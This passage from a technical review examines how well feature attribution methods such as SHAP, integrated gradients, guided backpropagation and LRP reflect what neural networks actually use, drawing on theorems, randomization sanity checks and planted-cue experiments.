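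They also trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets, and used attributions to answer the two questions about recourse and spurious features. In some of these tests, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Local methods such as the gradient, which are confined to the neighbourhood of the input, did better. Training ten networks guards against results peculiar to one of them. But both questions are about local behaviour, which gave local methods an advantage. A test of how much each feature contributed to the difference from the baseline would have favoured integrated gradients and SHAP.

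The experiments matter because the theorem alone gives no error rate for the networks that training usually produces. Its sensitivity and specificity are minimums over all models in a class, so a single model can lower them. A user who knows more about the model has a smaller class to consider. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as income increases, the function $g$ is excluded, and a nonzero SHAP or integrated-gradients score for an income above the baseline has the right sign. Banks can impose this restriction during training, but users of an unrestricted image classifier seldom know anything comparable about it.

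The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and a nonzero slope does give the right direction for small enough changes. The safe distance depends on the curvature. If the slope is $s$ at the input and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, any step shorter than $2|s|/L$ moves the output the way the slope indicates. For $x^2 - x$ at 0.75, $s$ is 0.5 and $L$ is 2, so steps shorter than 0.5 are safe. Lowering $x$ by exactly 0.5 leaves the output unchanged. For a network, hardly anyone knows $L$, and an applicant considering a raise of several thousand dollars may be well beyond the safe distance.

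### Completeness against local behaviour

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, reach a related conclusion by counting. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and its output within each region is $w \cdot x + b$ for some weights $w$ and a constant $b$. They call a method weakly dependent on the input if its scores depend only on a region's $w$ and $b$, and so stay the same throughout that region. The gradient has this property because it equals $w$.

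Completeness in the usual sense requires the total of the scores to change whenever the output changes, so the scores cannot stay constant across a region where the output varies. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result by using a weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that *some* formula can recover the output from the scores and the input together. The gradient of a model $w \cdot x$ satisfies this definition, because multiplying the weights by the inputs and adding up gives the output.

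A linear function of $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters, but an attribution has only $D$ scores. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores, and since their outputs differ somewhere in the region, no formula can recover both outputs from the scores. (This step requires the scores to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, one score could store two parameters by interleaving their digits.) The argument extends to the difference between the output and its baseline value, except in networks without constant terms and in cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region.

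A small example shows what the conflict looks like to a user:

$$f = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

When both inputs are below 1, the function is $x_1 + 3x_2$. When both are above 1, it is $3x_1 + x_2$. Srinivas and Fleuret's version uses the same two formulas and jumps to 0 elsewhere, but a continuous function gives the same scores. The baseline is (0, 0).

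| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

All three inputs follow the same linear formula, and at each of them the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Integrated gradients nevertheless rank $x_2$ higher at the first input, the two equally at the second, and $x_1$ higher at the third, because the line from the baseline passes through a region where the output is more sensitive to $x_2$. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive. As with the investor's two questions, both columns are correct, but someone who reads the second as a measure of sensitivity will wrongly conclude that $x_2$ has the greater effect at (1.5, 1.5).

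Their remedy is to give up the limit of one score per feature. In a ReLU network each unit can add a constant, called a bias, to its input. If $b$ now stands for all these biases, the output splits exactly into two sums:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradients, which consist of the input gradients and the bias terms, satisfy both conditions. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, full-gradients assign the entire output to the constant 1 at the front. This is accurate, but it doesn't tell the user that the output would fall if $x$ went back to 0. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret merge the bias terms into a single picture, which they acknowledge cannot satisfy both conditions because it is an ordinary attribution again.

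### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

The proofs so far compare attributions with local behaviour. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares exact Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets of features. A subset is sufficient here only if fixing its features guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset, and irrelevant otherwise.

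The two notions can give opposite rankings even when a model has only two inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 4 if $x_2 = 0$ and 0 if $x_2 = 1$. The four input combinations are equally likely, and the user wants an explanation of the output 1 at (1, 1). Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees that output, but fixing $x_2 = 1$ doesn't, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

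The average output is 1.5 before either input is known. If $x_1$ comes first, the average drops to 1, and learning $x_2$ doesn't change it. If $x_2$ comes first, the average drops to 0.5, and learning $x_1$ then raises it to 1. The contributions of $x_1$ are −0.5 and +0.5, so its Shapley value is 0, even though $x_1$ alone determines the output. Those of $x_2$ are 0 and −1, so its Shapley value is −0.5, which is the whole difference between the output and the initial average.

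Huang and Marques-Silva study functions whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. One such function outputs $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$. At (1, 0, 1), the first two inputs guarantee the output 0, so $x_3$ is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), all three inputs are relevant, but $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva also searched functions of three and four inputs by computer, found complete reversals, and described the various faults as not at all uncommon. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the reversals to functions with any number of inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

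Their paper also describes a separate problem with the SHAP program, which ranked features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for only 113 (3.5%) of 3,200 inputs from six small datasets. More computation or a better algorithm could reduce this estimation error, but the reversals remain even when the Shapley values are calculated exactly.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, conclude that Shapley values can mislead people in medicine and other high-stakes fields. The mathematics supports the narrower claim that they mislead a user who takes a nonzero score as proof that the feature was needed for this prediction, or a zero as proof that it wasn't. In the example with outputs 0, 1 and 4, the score of $x_2$ correctly reflects how knowing $x_2$ changes the expected output. Someone who wants the output to be 4 also has to change both inputs, so it would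 be bad advice to ignore $x_2$ as "irrelevant". The same conflict arose in Camburu and colleagues' film-review example.

### Changing the game

Huang and Marques-Silva at first doubted that a new definition of the Shapley value would help. For certain logical circuits, programs can compute the usual Shapley values quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known and most computer scientists expect none. A score that is 0 exactly for irrelevant features would show which features are relevant, so computing it must be at least as hard as deciding relevance. They suggested listing all minimal sufficient subsets and ranking features by how often they occur, with more weight for small subsets, although the number of subsets can grow exponentially.

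Later proposals keep Shapley's formula but change the payoff it divides, $v(S)$. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the faults to using expected outputs as the payoff. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) argues that Shapley's axioms are not enough for explanation, because the game itself depends on the model and the prediction. *The Explanation Game* (2025) bases the payoff on whether fixing the features in $S$ is sufficient for the prediction. If $v(S)$ is 1 when they suffice and 0 otherwise, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0 in the example above, as critics of the old scores wanted. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops the approach with a second formula from the study of voting power, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires corrected scores to be 0 if and only if the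 feature is irrelevant.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* finds that the new game's payoffs are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, although simple changes to the SHAP software achieve some of the desired properties. With a payoff of 0 or 1, the scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, since fixing more features can never make a sufficient set insufficient. At (1, 1), the new payoff also gives each input one half for both OR and AND, so the scores still don't distinguish the two functions. The change makes it valid to infer from a score of 0 that a feature is irrelevant, but a list with one number per feature otherwise has the same limits as before.

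### Querying the model directly

A user with a well-defined question can often answer it without an attribution. The loan applicant can run the model twice, once with the present income and once with the higher income, and compare the outputs. Under completeness, the totals of the attributions for these two inputs also differ by exactly $f(x_{\text{new}}) - f(x)$, because the baseline term cancels, but the two runs already give this difference. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is defined, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many more complicated methods.

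The number of model runs needed depends on the question. To estimate how often the output rises when several features change at random within stated limits, 2,500 random changes give a standard error of at most one percentage point, however many features there are. Showing that the output never changes noticeably anywhere in a region is much harder, because any finite sample can miss a narrow spike unless there is a limit on how steep the model can be. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example that needs roughly 20,000 queries, but the same reasoning requires about 22 million if the change is largest at a corner of the sampled region, where random points seldom land.

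Querying a model can also involve running it on impossible inputs, as marginal removal does. For example, if an applicant's income is raised but the tax paid stays the same, the new input may describe a person who couldn't exist, so someone has to decide which other features should change too.

Querying a model is least useful to people who don't yet know what to ask. An attribution can suggest a cue to test, such as the snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf photographs, even if its scores are no proof of how the model behaves near a given input. A developer can then replace the background in a few hundred photographs and count how many of the model's labels change.

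## Tests that scramble the trained network

An attribution can suggest a cue worth testing only if it depends on the model, and some convincing maps barely depend on it. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph, uses no model, yet its output looks much like the maps from some attribution methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out this resemblance and proposed two tests that destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes.

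### Random weights and shuffled labels

The parameter randomization test compares a trained network's attribution map for an image with the maps computed as its weights are replaced with random numbers. The randomization starts at the top layer, which produces the class scores, and extends to each lower layer in turn until no trained weights are left, with a new map computed at each step. A variant randomizes a single layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

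They scored the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by score, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. All four are close to 0 when one of the maps is random noise.

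The companion test trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues' network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared this network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Weights randomized | Labels shuffled |
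|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | map hardly changes | map still covers most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | outline stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for one with completely random weights, so the picture couldn't help anyone debug the network.

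The last row of the table depends on the measure of similarity. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation for integrated gradients and gradient times input fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. A linear model shows why. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0), and draw two unrelated sets of random weights. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0 under both sets. The signed scores have a correlation of about 0, but the absolute scores have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both maps rank every white pixel above every black one and so show the same shape when the signs are ignored.

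Multiplying by the input makes some attribution methods appear insensitive to randomization of the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested several methods without this multiplication and found that DeepLIFT and every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responded to randomization. The multiplication isn't a mistake, though, because integrated gradients needs it for completeness.

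### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation gives a clear picture even for a random network. Take a convolutional layer whose filters $w$ have random weights with standard deviation $c$, and let $y$ be one small patch of the image. A filter passes a signal back only if it responded to the patch, that is, if $w \cdot y > 0$. Averaged over many filters, the signal is

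$$E\big[\, w \cdot \mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0] \,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The filters that respond to a patch $y$ all have a positive dot product with it. Their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel, so the average filter looks like the patch. Guided backpropagation discards negative backward signals, so it adds these filters with only positive weights, and the sum still resembles the patch. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Adding up the overlapping patches gives approximately the original image, whichever class the user asked about.

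The argument holds only when there are many filters relative to the size of a patch. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random network with 256 filters, but noise from one where each of 4,096 units was connected to the whole photograph. Depth made little difference, as a random copy of VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, gave much the same picture as the shallow 256-filter network.

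Training makes the picture somewhat cleaner, because the first layers learn to respond to edges and other patterns, and patches without them drop out. Nie and colleagues found that this filtering depends on the trained convolutional layers, and hardly at all on whether the final layers, which combine the patterns into class scores, are trained or random. They also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The two gradient maps differed far more than the two guided backpropagation maps. When they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby" (a fur hat), the gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map barely changed.

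Guided backpropagation depends on the model, but mainly on its early layers. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change however many layers they randomized, partly because of a programming error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomized. Their corrected maps still did not change when the last layer was randomized, which is more damaging because the last layer decides the class.

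### Rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in a much larger group of methods, including several versions of LRP. The rule for LRP given earlier lets a unit receive a negative share. A popular alternative, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^+} \, R_j$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ turns negative numbers into 0. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Because software rescales the map before showing it, the multiple makes no difference to the picture.

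A network with two units per layer illustrates this. Suppose each unit receives two thirds of its counterpart's score in the layer above and one third of the other unit's score. An explanation of "cat" starts at the top layer with scores of (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1). One layer down, the scores are (0.67, 0.33) for "cat" and (0.33, 0.67) for "dog". After five layers, they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), and a user could no longer tell which class the map explains.

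Real networks behaved similarly. Sixt and colleagues used a $z^+$ version of LRP on VGG-16 to compute maps of one photograph for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After rescaling, the two maps differed by a total of only 0.000371. They also sent pairs of random vectors back through the layers and measured the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means the same direction. Even in a six-layer network, the median for this version of LRP exceeded 0.999999.

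DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that passed. It tracks positive and negative scores separately, but at every layer a negative score that passes through a negative weight is counted as positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this conversion, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. This is good evidence that the missing negative scores cause the failure. The basic LRP rule also avoids this failure, because in networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling it equals gradient times input. A statement that "LRP fails" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which LRP rule was used.

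Other researchers had noticed that the maps were the same for every class and had proposed repairs, such as using the basic rule in the last layers and a positive one below. On VGG-16, this repair made the maps respond to randomization, but the later layers could only brighten or dim whole regions, not pick out different details. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this limitation may matter little for maps of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, because local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain no competing evidence for another class.

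### When the map ought to stay the same

The randomization test assumes that the correct map for a random network differs from the correct map for the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether this holds depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network may well respond to it too. Two similar maps could then both be correct. The objection also applies to shuffled labels, because a network that memorises arbitrary labels for digits on a black background still has to tell the images apart by their strokes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a modified gradient times input whose maps no longer show the digit after label shuffling, but it isn't clear that the digit should have disappeared.

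Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. They also put pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from its maps for a random network. They concluded that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

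Their evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It doesn't refute the claim that the method produces the same map for every class. In both tasks, one object was irrelevant to every answer, so the early layers could learn to filter it out, which is consistent with Nie and colleagues' explanation. A harder test would use a single network that has to recognise both the espresso and the baboon, and request a map for only one of them.

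In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give another reason why a faithful map might change little. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, still trained, and $g$ is the upper part, now random. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so the pixel should score 0 both before and after randomization. They kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest. LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and left a lake and a lawn blank.

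The second reason is that skip connections copy a signal past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has many of them, the 1,000 class scores before and after randomizing a layer were often clearly correlated. If the output has hardly changed, the explanation shouldn't change much either. Anyone who runs the test should therefore also report how much the outputs changed.

### How noisy maps score well

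Binder and colleagues' other objection is to the scoring. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about 0, so their SSIM is close to 0, and a low SSIM counts as a good result. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so part of the gradient's success in the test may come from its noisiness. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot rank methods.

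They also found that this test disagrees with another common one, which covers parts of the image in order of their scores and measures how the output changes. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did substantially better on that test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. I don't think this vindicates them, because covering the edges of the main object is likely to hurt almost any classifier, and a map that redraws edges could do well for that reason alone.

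These difficulties don't undermine the principle that an explanation of a model must depend on the model, which Binder and colleagues accept, as do Yona and Greenfeld. Sixt and colleagues' comparison between classes avoids several of the difficulties because it leaves the network intact and changes only the class being explained. Their measurement with random vectors avoids more of them, since it needs neither a random network nor SSIM.

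### Untrained networks as a null hypothesis

A different use of random networks comes from statistics. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" regions because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, since many methods, including feature attribution, return plausible findings for networks that have learned nothing.

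The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. One chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomized copies. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

The paper tested probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. A random network evidently preserves enough information about the words for a probe to predict sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the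 random copies.

For attribution, the paper suggests that $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of intervening on the features. But a perfect attribution method would describe every network correctly, so its correlation would be 1 on the trained network and on every random copy. The p-value would be 1, and the perfect method would look like a dead salmon. The test makes more sense for a claim about what training produced. For example, if a developer reports that 60% of the total score falls on the tumour in a set of scans, the test can show whether random networks also put 60% there, perhaps because the tumour is the brightest thing in the picture.

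The paper treats such comparisons as a low bar, because they cannot show which of several incompatible explanations is right when all fit the trained network equally well.

### Passing without being faithful

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise treats the randomization test as a minimum requirement for any explanation method. False scores can easily pass it. For instance, multiplying every gradient by −1 makes each score give the wrong direction, but randomizing the weights changes the reversed maps exactly as much as the originals, so the reversed gradient passes whenever the original does.

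A failure is more informative than a pass, provided the outputs changed and the correct map should have changed with them. The $z^+$ rules and guided backpropagation fail even when the network is unchanged and only the class being explained changes, so they are a poor choice for explaining why a network chose one class over another.

Researchers still sometimes read too much into a passed randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that maps from before and after randomization have a low rank correlation and a higher Pearson correlation. It takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights, and the reversed gradient also depends on them.

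## Measuring errors with planted answers and by removing features

A reversed gradient passes the randomization test even though every score has the wrong sign. To catch such errors, researchers need cases where they know the right scores, or at least know which features should score zero. They can plant the answer by building the data so that certain features must matter and others can't. On ordinary data nobody knows the right scores, so researchers usually remove the highest-scoring features instead and measure how much the model's output changes.

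### Suppressors in a linear model

Haufe's research group planted suppressor variables, like the pure noise measurement in the earlier example, in artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum of a signal, a distractor and noise. The signal is a fixed pattern of two blobs, at the upper left and lower left, and its sign depends on the class. The distractor is a fixed pattern of two blobs, at the upper left and upper right, and its strength varies randomly, regardless of class. The upper-right blob therefore contains no information about the class, but a model can use it to measure the distractor and subtract the distractor from the upper left, where the two patterns overlap.

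The group made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. The classifiers were nearly perfect at the strongest signal. The group counted a pixel as important if its value was statistically associated with the class. They then computed the AUROC, the probability that a random important pixel scores higher than a random unimportant one, for which guessing gives 0.5.

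LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the data and records how much worse the model gets. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, but both gave considerable weight to the upper right blob. LRP and permutation importance gave it much more weight than they gave the lower left blob, where the signal appears without the distractor. Methods based on how each pixel varies with the classifier's output did best, and were close to perfect at the strongest signal.

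As with the earlier suppressors, the high scores at the upper right are errors only if the goal is to find which pixels differ between the classes, because the classifier does use that blob. The benchmark's definition of importance also favours the top-ranked methods. A plain correlation between each pixel and the class label ranked just below them, although it ignores the model. Two of the top-ranked methods produced maps for single images that barely resembled those images, so the maps probably described the training data as a whole.

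### Networks that have to use the planted cue

A developer who wants to know what a network relies on needs a different planted answer, a feature that the network certainly uses. A watermark on every photograph of one class isn't enough, because the network may ignore it and recognise the objects instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by randomly changing some labels. They keep each photograph's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, and only then add a cue to the photographs whose new label is positive. Without the cue, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original content of the photographs doesn't help predict the new labels. A network that then labels 95% of 200 test photographs correctly must have used the cue, since the probability of doing as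 well by guessing is below $10^{-43}$.

They trained 100 networks in this way, each on two bird species that are hard to tell apart. The cues imitate accidents of data collection: a watermark, blurring around the edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noisy pixels. Seventy networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, Zhou and colleagues computed the share of the total score that fell inside the region $F$ that the cue can occupy:

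$$\text{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

They expected a share of nearly 100%. None of the five methods they tried (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for cues that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that a map of random numbers would get.

As accuracy rises during training, the network must rely more on the cue, but the share rose steadily only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP's share also rose with the size of the watermark's lettering, which is unhelpful because people most need attributions for cues they would otherwise miss.

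The methods did especially poorly on photographs without the watermark. A network can rely on the absence of a cue, so Zhou and colleagues also counted scores in the empty region as correct. Most maps still located the watermark better when it was present. The network may detect watermarks and output "negative" by default when there is none, which leaves nothing in the image for a map to highlight. LIME is also limited because it can hide a watermark by switching off part of the image but can't create one.

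When the labels are only partly spoiled, the cue's correct share is a range. Suppose $r = 0.7$ and the network is perfect. Its accuracy is 50% with no information, at most 70% with the original content alone, and 100% with the cue, whether or not the original content is available. If Shapley's formula divides the gain in accuracy, the cue adds 50 points when it comes first and at least 30 when it comes second, an average of at least 40. The original content adds at most 20 points when it comes first and none when it comes second, an average of at most 10. The cue's share should therefore be at least 80% in this example and at least $1.5 - r$ in general. Across another 120 networks, the share SHAP assigned to the cue fell clearly as $r$ rose when the cue was a watermark, but not for the other cues.

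A share below 100% is not necessarily all error, for two reasons. First, the measure adds up absolute scores over tens of thousands of pixels, so even small scores outside the region can add up to a large part of the total. If a cue covers 10% of the image and each of its pixels scores ten times as much as a pixel elsewhere, its share is only 53%, though it would stand out clearly. Second, spoiling the labels guarantees only what the network needs for its *accuracy*. A network could label a photograph positive because of the watermark and still be slightly more confident when the background is dark. A correct attribution would show this dependence on the background even though it changes no labels. Neither reason explains why the share hardly rose in most cases as the networks came to depend more on the cue.

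Planted answers are even less certain when the labels haven't been spoiled. Zhou and colleagues checked the dataset from an earlier debugging test by Adebayo's group, in which the background perfectly predicts whether a photograph shows a dog or a bird. A network trained on it was highly accurate both on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the animal could have been right. Testing the network with the animal cut out doesn't show whether it relies on the background, because a dog-shaped hole also identifies a dog.

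They applied the same idea to 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in reviews labelled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. The network used attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight before combining the words, and people sometimes read these weights as attributions. The network was over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%. The weights were a poor guide to what the network used, possibly because the layer below had already mixed each word with its neighbours. Attention to the noun after an article can therefore carry information about the article.

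Rationale models, which select some of the words in a review and classify it from those words alone, did much better on this task. All but one selected the articles almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues then made the articles depend on the label in only one half of each review and chose those in the other half at random. The models now often selected the uninformative articles as well. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to train a network that has to use a known cue, and to check that the attribution method finds this cue before applying the method to the real network.

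### Watermarks on cats and dogs

An attribution method might find a planted watermark only because watermarks stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by varying whether the watermark predicted the animal in the training data. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, a pale, translucent logo with lettering appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each. The third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, combining five data splits with five random starting points.

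The confounded networks used the watermark. Their AUROC, here the probability of scoring a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on test photographs with the same pattern of watermarks as in training. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks' AUROC was about 0.89 on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then made attribution maps of each network's output for every test photograph, with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation), and two kinds of LRP. LRP-ε is the basic rule, and LRP-αβ weighs positive and negative contributions separately. For each map, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. They call this ratio the relative importance of the watermark, and a value of 1 means that its pixels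 scored no higher on average than the image as a whole.

If the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned, the ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. The ratios below are averages over watermarked photographs of cats and dogs.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
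| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

An edge detector gave 1.7. For the same photographs without the watermark, all the methods gave ratios between about 1.0 and 1.2.

Clark and colleagues measured the two influences by $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in the ratio that a factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the training set was confounded or balanced accounted for 2% or 3%. These last figures can understate the influence of training because they leave out the networks that had never seen a watermark. With all three training sets included, training accounted for 8% to 31%, but most of that comes from the high ratios in the last column, where the watermark was new to the network, rather than from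 any association between the watermark and dogs.

The comparison between the first two columns is discouraging for a developer looking for spurious cues. The confounded networks had higher ratios, and the difference is clearly statistically significant. But a developer has only one network and one map, with no others for comparison, and cannot tell from a ratio of 1.8 whether the network has learned to use watermarks to identify dogs.

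It is harder to say whether the high ratios are false, since nobody knows the correct ratio for any of these networks. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.85 on the confounded test set, so these networks did react to watermarks, and a map that highlights the watermark for one of them is at least partly right. The balanced networks may also have needed the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to subtract the logo from the part of the animal it covered. A more direct test would measure how much each network's output changes when the watermark is added to a photograph, and check whether the ratio rises with that change.

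Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest shade and 0 for the lightest. The photographs showed the same things, and new networks learned them equally well. But the watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and it did so for integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave higher ratios with the watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly follow salience, especially the raw size of the pixel values.

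The methods that reversed did so largely because of the same baseline problem. Their default reference is an input of zeros, which is a black picture in the usual encoding and a white one after the inversion. If the output rises steadily with a pixel's brightness at a rate $s$, a pixel of brightness 0.9 scores $0.9s$ against black but $-0.1s$ against white. Accepting the default is therefore risky, because whether a pale watermark looks important then depends on an arbitrary choice of encoding.

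In a companion experiment on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, they changed the lightness of the whole image. Networks trained with darkened animals and lightened vehicles fell from an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. For four of the five methods, the share of importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test photograph was, regardless of how the network was trained. The exception was deconvolution, whose lightness scores responded to darkening and lightening only in networks that had learned to use those changes.

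The study covers one type of small network and default settings, and it controls only the watermark and the lightness, so the animals themselves may have scored higher. Within those limits, it casts doubt on a well-known success. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to discover that a network was recognising horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The discovery was real, but the LRP map might have looked similar if the watermark had been equally common on the other photographs. The map was informative only because of the separate observation that the watermark was associated with horses.

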